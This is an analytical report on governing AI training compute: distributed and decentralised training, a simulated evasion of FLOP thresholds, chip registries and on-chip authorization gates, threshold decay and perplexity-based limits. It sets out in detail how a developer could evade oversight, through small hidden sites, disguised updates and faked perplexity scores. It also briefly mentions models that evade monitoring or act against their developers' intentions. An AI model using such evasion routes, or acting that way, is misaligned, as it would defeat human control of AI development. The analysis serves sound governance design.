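*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of multi-site training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several distant places, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and no central body coordinates the run.

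Multi-party authorization can work as usual for distributed training run by one organisation, because that organisation can apply for the signatures and be held responsible if it trains without them. A fully decentralised run would have no applicant, and Kryś and colleagues warn that there might also be no way to shut it down. They also see a benefit, because models that many people train and own together could counter the concentration of power.

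No project had become fully decentralised when *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) was written. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program scored the contributions and chose which to include. *Agora* describes a run that anyone could join, but a single program decided which machines to admit. Whoever operates such a program could be held responsible for the run.

Distributed training threatens an authorization gate mainly when a single well-funded organisation does it, because a leader who wanted to train a model in secret would be unlikely to recruit volunteers on the internet. Decentralised projects matter because they publish methods that such an organisation could use.

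### What developers have trained over the internet

| Run | Weights | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 sites with 8 chips each |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 sites at a time, with at least 8 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 chips in five US data centres |

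Covenant-72B appears to be the largest of these runs so far by computation, at about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Its sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 of about the same size. It did worse on some tests of common sense. These results show that the method works, but not that it can compete with current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

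Later projects have trained larger models but for much less time. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test that stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with 176 billion weights on four machines. The network that hosted Covenant-72B later produced a smaller model, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

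In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers would have to assemble so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, would have needed 100 days at its peak speed to do 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The difficulty of recruiting volunteers wouldn't limit an organisation with billions of dollars.

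### A simulated evasion

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built the simulator behind *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to estimate what such an organisation could do. In 2025 Rahman's colleagues had proposed an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and make owners register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman assumed that the evader keeps every site below that size, connects the sites at 100 Mbps, and has up to 740 days to finish.

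The simulator starts with the operations that the chips perform and deducts several losses. Letting the copies drift apart between exchanges wastes 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 per cent. The biggest loss in most runs comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. It can waste 10 to 85 per cent of the work and grows with the number of copies. If the model is too big for one site, the evader has to split it between sites and compress the data that passes between its layers, which wastes more.

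A further penalty comes from memory. A small site can hold only a small model, and beyond a certain point more training on a small model is a poor use of computation. The simulator therefore also estimates how much computation a single large cluster would need to produce an equally good model:

| Computation after the first losses | Rule the evader would break | Cost of hardware | Computation a single cluster would need |
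|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's proposed ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 (the cheapest set-up overshoots the target) |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Going from the second row to the third multiplies the cost by more than 120 but improves the model only as much as tripling the computation in a single cluster would. In the $31 million run, 100 operations do the work of 23 in a single cluster, and in the $3.8 billion run they do the work of 8. Rahman estimates that 10^25 FLOP is about three times as expensive spread over small sites as in one cluster. A single cluster's cost rises roughly in proportion to the work, so 10^26 FLOP would be about 37 times as expensive spread over small sites.

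Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those now at the frontier. The simulator's figures only weakly support this. The $3.8 billion model matches what a single cluster could do with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. An evader would have newer methods, though. Rahman considers the memory penalty too harsh for mild cases, because developers often overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. But the $3.8 billion model would get about fifty times the optimal amount of training for its size.

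The 740-day time limit also favours the evader, because it applies only if an international agreement has made AI progress very slow. Requiring authorization for frontier runs would not do that by itself. Without such an agreement, somebody who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake a run that takes too long. Rahman calculates that at today's rates of progress this limits a run to about four and a half months. An evader with that much time would need more than five times as much hardware, which would cost over $20 billion for 10^26 FLOP. Rahman argues that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but hardware chosen to reach 10^25 FLOP in 740 days would do only a quarter of that work in six months.

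All these figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. At 2,000 sites, more cautious assumptions about splitting the model between sites would cut the quality-adjusted computation by 49 per cent. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough fresh training text and that no site is late with an update. The costs cover only hardware, not staff, electricity or secrecy.

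Some errors may run the other way. The simulator originally assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B was later trained with 146-fold compression and hardly any loss. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., 2026) presents a method in which each site swaps small parts of its weights with several others. This limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows, which is the largest loss in Rahman's model. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is the most reliable, since training Covenant-72B already used half that much compute. The estimate for 10^26 could be far too high or far too low.

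### Cost against bandwidth

Rahman also calculated the cheapest hardware for 10^25 FLOP at different connection speeds:

| Connection at each site | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | $13 million |
| 300 Mbps | $19 million |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million |
| 30 Mbps | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion |

Increasing connection speed beyond 100 Mbps saves the evader relatively little. Below 30 Mbps, the cost rises sharply because the copies have to train separately for longer or the evader has to split the model over far more sites.

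The table helps explain why Scher and Thiergart recommend bandwidth caps while Rahman advises against them. Scher and Thiergart would apply the cap to a data centre that inspectors already monitor, limiting its connections to about 1 Mbps for each pod of 128 chips. That is a tenth of the slowest speed in the table, shared among eight times as many chips as one of Rahman's sites may have. Larger pods would help a cheat by reducing the number of copies of the model needed, but the cap should still be a severe hindrance.

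Rahman is referring to a cap on the public internet, where the regulator doesn't know which connections lead to AI chips. A site in the simulation needs less than 40 Mbps, while the average American household has 57 Mbps for uploads and 310 Mbps for downloads. To stop the evader, a regulator would have to slow everyone's internet to a fraction of its present speed. Watching the traffic wouldn't help much either, because it is encrypted and no heavier than a household's. A cap can therefore restrain chips the regulator has already found, but it doesn't help find others.

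### Finding the sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
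| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. None of the six gets a high rating against a state, which is a problem for an authorization requirement meant to restrain governments as well as companies.

In a chip registry, owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. Servers at known places could also check roughly where newer chips are by timing their replies to signals, since a reply can't travel faster than light. Distributed training wastes computation, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer would and has more chips to hide.

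The registry would have to be nearly complete, however. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025. At the prices Rahman uses, $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100s with their servers and networking, or half of 1 per cent of that stock. A registry that located 99 per cent of the chips would miss twice as many as the evader needs, though they would be scattered among many owners. The 600 or so chips that $31 million buys would be fewer than the rounding error in the count. If the government that keeps the registry is the evader, it can leave its own chips out, so several keyholders would each need a copy and a way to check it.

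The memory limit closes a loophole in MIRI's proposed agreement. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below the speed of 16 H100s and still hold a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The hospital's eight chips would fall below both limits if they were H100s. MIRI wrote in April that the change would nearly double the evader's costs. Rahman's paper, published the next month, estimates an increase of roughly 50 per cent for 10^25 FLOP, with about five times as many sites. An extra $15 million would not deter a rich developer, but five times as many sites would be much harder to keep secret.

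Every additional site needs technicians to install and repair the chips, and any of them could report a violation. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Rewards work less well against a state that can threaten its staff and that no foreign regulator can fine.

A tip would lead to an inspection, and inspectors would then have to prove what the site was for. The proposed agreement already covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", so distributed training would be illegal even without the memory limit. But an owner with a few machines in a back room could claim to be using them for something else. Closing one site might not stop the run, because methods like Google's can continue when some groups drop out. Rahman recommends raiding all suspected sites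 at once.

### A gate in every chip

A rule that requires clusters to register has to set a minimum size, and a developer can evade it by keeping each site below that size. A gate built into each chip applies at any site size. In the flexHEG design, the sites' compute logs would merge whenever the sites averaged their updates, so the total would reach 10^26 FLOP whether the chips were in one building or thousands. The chips would then stop until the keyholders signed an authorization.

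To avoid this, the evader would have to pass the updates off as outside data. The few seconds' delay that Petrie and Aarne suggested for such data would have little effect. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates every 21 minutes, so even a 30-second delay would slow them by only about 2 per cent.

Petrie and Aarne's limit on unexplained data would work better. In the Covenant-72B run, each site sent about 68 updates a day, each about two gigabytes even after compression. If the chips accepted only one gigabyte of unexplained data a day, each site would have to train alone for at least two days, or about 4,000 steps, between exchanges, instead of the 30 steps in the actual run. The sites' copies of the model would drift much further apart. Larger models would need larger updates, so they would reach the limit sooner.

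The fixed sets that Kulp and colleagues proposed, which restrict fast links to chips in the same pod, would also apply to every chip. Rahman writes that fixed sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. But DiLoCo doesn't need fast links between sites, so fixed sets would block it only if they also held the pod's outside connection well below 30 Mbps.

These mechanisms work only on chips with the gate, which no AI chip in use today has. Manufacturers can't add them to most existing chips, and an evader can mix old and new hardware in one run. For years after gated chips went on sale, the keyholders would have to rely on registries, informants and inspections to account for the older ones.

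Consumer graphics cards might remain permanently exempt from multi-party authorization, as Buterin's scheme would allow. The machines that trained Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which for a model of that size is about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed they would need about 360 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

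## Why a fixed FLOP threshold loses force

The estimate of 360 years assumes that a model worth gating will always take 10^26 FLOP to train. If better methods instead cut the computation needed to train an equally good model by two-thirds each year, the same consumer machines could train one in 13 years with the methods of three years from now, and in about 18 months with those of five years from now. A limit fixed in FLOP therefore weakens over time even if everybody obeys it.

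### The thresholds in law

Governments have used FLOP thresholds mainly to decide which developers must report on their models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists several of these rules and the international ban that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the two American state laws.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status | Main duties |
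|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023 to January 2025 | report the run and security practices to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | duties since August 2025 | evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | since January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
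| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | from 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | 10^24, or 10^23 for fine-tuning | proposal | no training above the threshold, monitoring from 10^22 |

None of the four laws requires multi-party approval, so a developer that crosses the threshold can keep training while it completes the paperwork. The hospital's job, at just under 10^22 FLOP, would fall outside even the monitored range of the proposed ban.

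### How the threshold decays

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Developers raise it by selecting better training text, redesigning the model or changing how they update the weights. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language models halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. At that rate:

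FLOP needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 3^*t*

The table shows how long the same capability would take to train on 100,000 chips and on the university group's 1,000, all H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed:

| Years after the rule | FLOP needed | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 11 months |
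| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 26 hours | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 hours | 5 weeks |

After three years, a training run about the size of DeepSeek V3's would reach the capability that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was originally meant to cover.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But none of the runs exceeded 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold, and the tests were fairly easy. Patel and Han also think that model research mattered mostly because it made much larger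 runs possible, a benefit their measure leaves out.

### Seven times faster, but in loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that bear on the rate at the frontier. They give the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its score would be:

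(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

A lower score is better. Developers also call this number the pretraining loss, and its exponential is the perplexity, which is about 2.2 for a score of 0.8. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent to at least 45 per cent.

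Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that the number of FLOP needed for a given capability is now falling seven times as fast. If each tripling of effective computation lowers the loss by the same amount, and the earlier slope reflected one tripling a year, the new slope would imply 7.1 triplings a year, a gain of about 2,400-fold. That is far beyond any estimate of algorithmic progress above, so something else probably explains much of the change.

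Larger training runs are one possible explanation for the lower scores. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it plots scores against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. The test text is another possible explanation. It comes from OpenAI's own code, so a developer could lower the score by training on a larger share of code.

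The acceleration could also reflect measurement problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the test set is small, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

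The loss data therefore justify less confidence in any fixed yearly rate, but they don't establish a new one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave more direct evidence about FLOP on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

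*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the number very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 would have let some 2026 frontier models through without a signature. OpenAI's GPT-5 would also have passed if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right.

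### More actors, and leaders further ahead

Efficiency gains let more developers reach a given capability. They also let the largest developers train better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect.

Suppose one developer can use 10^24 FLOP for a training run and another can use 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years the smaller developer can match what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would have achieved at the start, and the larger one can match what 2.7 × 10^27 would have achieved. If the larger one also increases its computation fourfold a year, as the biggest runs have done, it reaches the equivalent of 1.7 × 10^29. The smaller developer is then within about a factor of four of the old frontier, but the gap between the two developers has grown from 100-fold to about 6,400-fold.

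The access effect matters more for dangers that depend on absolute capability, such as help with making a weapon, and a fixed threshold misses a growing number of these dangerous runs every year. A leader trying to seize power needs an advantage over everyone who might resist, so the performance effect matters more in that case. A gate on the very largest runs would then still cover the right models if all developers had similar methods, but their methods differ. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a developer with better secret methods could lead with a smaller run.

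### A filter or a gate

Sara Hooker made a broader case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that smaller models often overtake larger ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She called the thresholds then in use shortsighted and recommended combining thresholds that adjust over time with other indicators of risk.

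Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, accepted that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk but defended it as a first filter because regulators can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the examination should determine what the developer has to do.

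Both positions reject the FLOP count as a measure of danger, but they differ on whether a crude measure is still worth having. It probably is for a filter, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to undergo some extra tests. Multi-party authorization depends more on the number, because keyholders never see a run below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore applies to authorization only if the keyholders examine each run before deciding, and it offers little help with dangerous runs that fall below the threshold.

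### Lowering the line every year

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its threshold, and SB 53 has a state agency recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. Anthropic, which called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

The right schedule depends on a rate that nobody knows. If the threshold starts at 10^26, keeping it at the same capability for three years means lowering it to:

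| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

Each time the threshold is lowered, more runs need approval. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, one of 10^25 costs $14 million, and one of 3.7 × 10^24 costs $5 million. The last is within the budget of many start-ups and some universities, and the university group with 1,000 chips would need approval after less than four months of work on one model. Many of these runs would produce models well behind the frontier, so the keyholders would spend much of their time on developers who pose no threat.

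Mechanisms for detecting large runs also work less well at a lower threshold. Seferis and Fist's rate limit, which comes from spreading the threshold over three years, would fall from about 1,000 H100s to about 40, and a provider would have to examine any customer who rented more. A pod of 176 chips, the size DeepSeek needs to serve its models, could reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 20 months, so a bandwidth cap around the pod would no longer rule out a forbidden run. Secret training across many sites would also be far cheaper, since Rahman estimates that the hardware for 10^24 FLOP costs less than a thousandth as much as the hardware for 10^26.

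Raising the threshold on a steady schedule doesn't fit the way developers now train either. Epoch AI notes that periodic updates could handle progress in pretraining alone, but that developers keep adding other ways to use computation, such as reasoning training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reasoning training that took a fifth as much computation as its pretraining. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining, so no single yearly factor describes both.

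If the limit is enforced on chips whose owners would resist installing a stricter one, the designers could program the chips in advance to lower the threshold over time and require signatures to slow the decline. If the keyholders disagreed, the threshold would keep falling on schedule. This needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back, and it builds a guess about future research into hardware that may last for years.

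### A line relative to the largest run

A regulator could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known run, such as a tenth. It would rise as the biggest developers scaled up, so the number of jobs needing approval would stay fairly stable, and start-ups and universities would stay well below the threshold. A relative threshold is suited to the risk of a small group pulling ahead of everyone else.

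A threshold set relative to the largest run works badly for some dangers. If the largest runs keep growing at their recent rate, a run the size of the world's largest would no longer need approval 20 months later, even though better algorithms would let it produce a more capable model than the original run did. A developer could also raise the threshold for everyone by wasting computation on one enormous run.

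The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's disclosure put it at a competitive disadvantage. A government could leave out its own secret project, but the threshold would then be too low and others would need extra approvals. More seriously, if the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, a more efficient rival that trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt.

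A rule could cover every sizeable run by a listed developer, regardless of the current compute record. Epoch AI suggests that regulation could apply to organisations, and the RAISE Act already applies its main duties only to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The keyholders would sign for Anthropic's runs above, say, 10^24 FLOP, but not for the university group's. However, the rule would miss developers that are not on the list, such as a secret government project.

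### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

A measure of the model itself would stay useful as algorithms improve, because it would reflect gains from any source. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare developers' models and set shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they understood and could monitor their models well enough.

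Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve. They did not specify in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Their proposal relies on promises by developers, whereas a gate would give several outside parties the power to refuse.

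Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has been a good research measure, tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. His main evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

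| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning produced the gains from GPT-4o to o3 but barely changed the loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

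He also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as useful, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

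Kaplan would track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures on unreleased models. These measures would answer his first objection, but they are much harder to collect than a loss. They also come too late for the keyholders to refuse the run, because no one can score a model until its training is finished.

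### Could a chip measure perplexity?

Testing a model the size of Llama 3 on a million tokens would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, at about two operations per weight for each token. That is roughly half an hour's work for one H100 and, spread over a cluster, negligible compared with a frontier run. A guarantee processor like the one in the flexHEG design could pause training at intervals, have the AI chips predict an agreed text, check a sample of their calculations and sign the score. If the score fell below the limit, training would stop until the keyholders approved its continuation.

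It would be hard to get an accurate score from a developer who wants a low one, the reverse of the usual problem, in which developers train on the benchmark questions to raise their scores. A developer could train a model on text in a private code, so that it did badly on the plain-text test, and then translate prompts into the code when using it. The processor would also need to identify the weights and the program that turns them into predictions, and the developer supplies both. The loss that the chips calculate during training is harder to fake, because the gradient is computed from it, but it depends on each developer's mix of text.

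Scores from different developers also need a common unit. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.9 per token, while another splits it into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.8. The second appears better, but its total loss is 240, compared with 225 for the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this if every model were tested on the same text. The text would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to do badly on it.

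A perplexity limit would also have trouble with the hospital. If the hospital's team started from a strong published model, the score would already be below the limit before training began. The rule would have to be based on improvement over the starting model, so the chip would need trustworthy scores for both models. The fine-tuned model might predict scan reports better but ordinary text slightly worse, in which case the job could go ahead.

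However, a frontier developer could use the same exemption by taking a base model that just met the limit and adding months of reinforcement learning. If the loss barely moved, as between GPT-4o and o3, the chip would register no improvement and never require a signature. The gate would still need to count FLOP to cover that stage.

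## Keeping metered data confidential from the keyholders

A gate collects information about a developer's most valuable work and passes some of it to the keyholders, who need enough to decide whether to sign. Because keyholders must be independent of the developer, they may include rival governments or officials with ties to its competitors. The developer will not want them to learn how its model works, what data it uses or when the run will finish. Cloud companies must also protect their customers' text, and a defence ministry may not want to describe a run at all.

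Every additional keyholder is another possible source of leaks. If each of five keyholders had a 5 per cent chance of leaking a developer's file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 per cent.

Leaks could also speed up the race between developers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer can use a rival's leaked breakthrough, and that the fear of leaks alone may push developers to hurry. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door that let government agencies listen to calls. Worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted, and a meter on AI chips could meet the same resistance.

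### From a yes or no to the full code

Keyholders could see anything from a single answer to the whole project:

| What the keyholders see | What they can judge | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run has reached the limit | whether it needs approval | that a very large run exists |
| The developer's name, the size requested and the dates | who is pulling ahead, and how fast | the schedule and the rough size of the cluster |
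| The kind of training and the results of agreed tests | whether the model has certain dangerous abilities | the developer's strategy and progress |
| Detailed meter readings | whether the work matches the declaration | possibly the model's architecture |
| Code, data and weights | almost anything, given time and expertise | everything |

The first level is enough to enforce a size limit, but keyholders deciding whether a run should go ahead need at least the second and third. The meter readings in the fourth level can reveal a lot, even though they seem less intrusive than the fifth level because they contain no code, weights or text.

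### What readings without content reveal

Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from inference with a probe on a chip's power cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues extracted far more detail from a similar source, the electromagnetic signals that five consumer graphics cards gave off while running neural networks. They reconstructed the networks' architectures from up to six metres away, identifying the layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and estimating settings such as layer sizes with 94.0 per cent accuracy. The tests covered only inference on single cards, so they do not show what someone could learn from thousands of chips training together.

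The weights can leak too. *Kraken* (2026) reports that GPU emissions leaked model parameters at close range, and that some leakage was measurable a metre away through glass.

Users' text is also at risk in mixture-of-experts models, because the choice of subnetworks, called experts, can reveal it. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested this on an open model with 24 layers, each of which picks 4 of its 32 experts for every token. From these choices alone, their program recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. The choices for one token can contain up to about 206 bits of information, while 18 bits are enough to specify any token in the model's vocabulary.

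The experiment covered one model and short passages, and the researchers had a complete record of the choices. Adding random errors to the record reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting such records as carefully as the text itself. This matters for metering because developers can put different experts on different chips, and a log of which chips were busy could approximate a record of the choices.

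A meter that takes fewer readings per second reveals less about the workload. Llama 3's 405-billion-weight model has 126 layers, and each training step of about 6.2 seconds runs through all of them forward and backward, so a layer takes about 25 milliseconds in each direction on average. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe worked nearly as well at 39,000 readings a second as at ten million, but even the lower rate gives about a thousand readings per layer in each direction. The detector for a whole building needed only two readings a second. That is too slow to separate one layer from the next, though it would still show how long each step takes. If the keyholders only need to know that a large run is under way, a meter that slow is safer.

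### Checking on the chip and releasing only the result

Developers would reveal least if the detailed readings never left the hardware. Petrie and colleagues describe how flexHEG's guarantee processors could condense their signed records of each chip's work, called receipts, in stages. If three chips contributed 3, 4 and 2 units of computation to a result, the processors would first add these to get 9 units, then replace the total with a signed statement that the result took fewer than 10. Only that statement would go to the keyholders. If the chips also enforced the limit themselves, the keyholders would need no report on runs that stayed below it.

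The same method can show that a developer has left nothing out. The processors would combine the receipts for all jobs and idle time until the receipts accounted for the chips' full capacity. A weather service could then prove, without describing its simulations, that it had done no AI training in a given month.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about a metered count. If the keyholders could repeatedly ask whether the count exceeds a limit, changing the limit each time, ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its possible range. The rules therefore have to fix the limits in advance.

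### Enclaves, and trusting the company that made them

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. Keyholders could use one to test a model without seeing its weights. The developer and the keyholders would read and agree on the test program. The developer would supply the encrypted weights, the keyholders would supply encrypted questions, and the hardware would decrypt both only for that program. The enclave would return a signed pass or fail result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of such confidential tests with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

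The secret questions are also harder to train against. The developer can limit the enclave's output to a few bits so that a malicious test could not extract the weights.

The keyholders can trust the result only as far as they trust the enclave. Baker and colleagues note that the chip maker usually decides which low-level software a chip will accept. A government that could pressure the maker might obtain a false signature or a way to read the secrets. They think the maker could transfer this power to an outside verifier, but the keyholders would still have to trust the chip's design and manufacture. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security features.

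Enclaves have also been hard to use at scale. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work for jobs that use several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. A year later, Ansari still called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation, citing the 2025 report.

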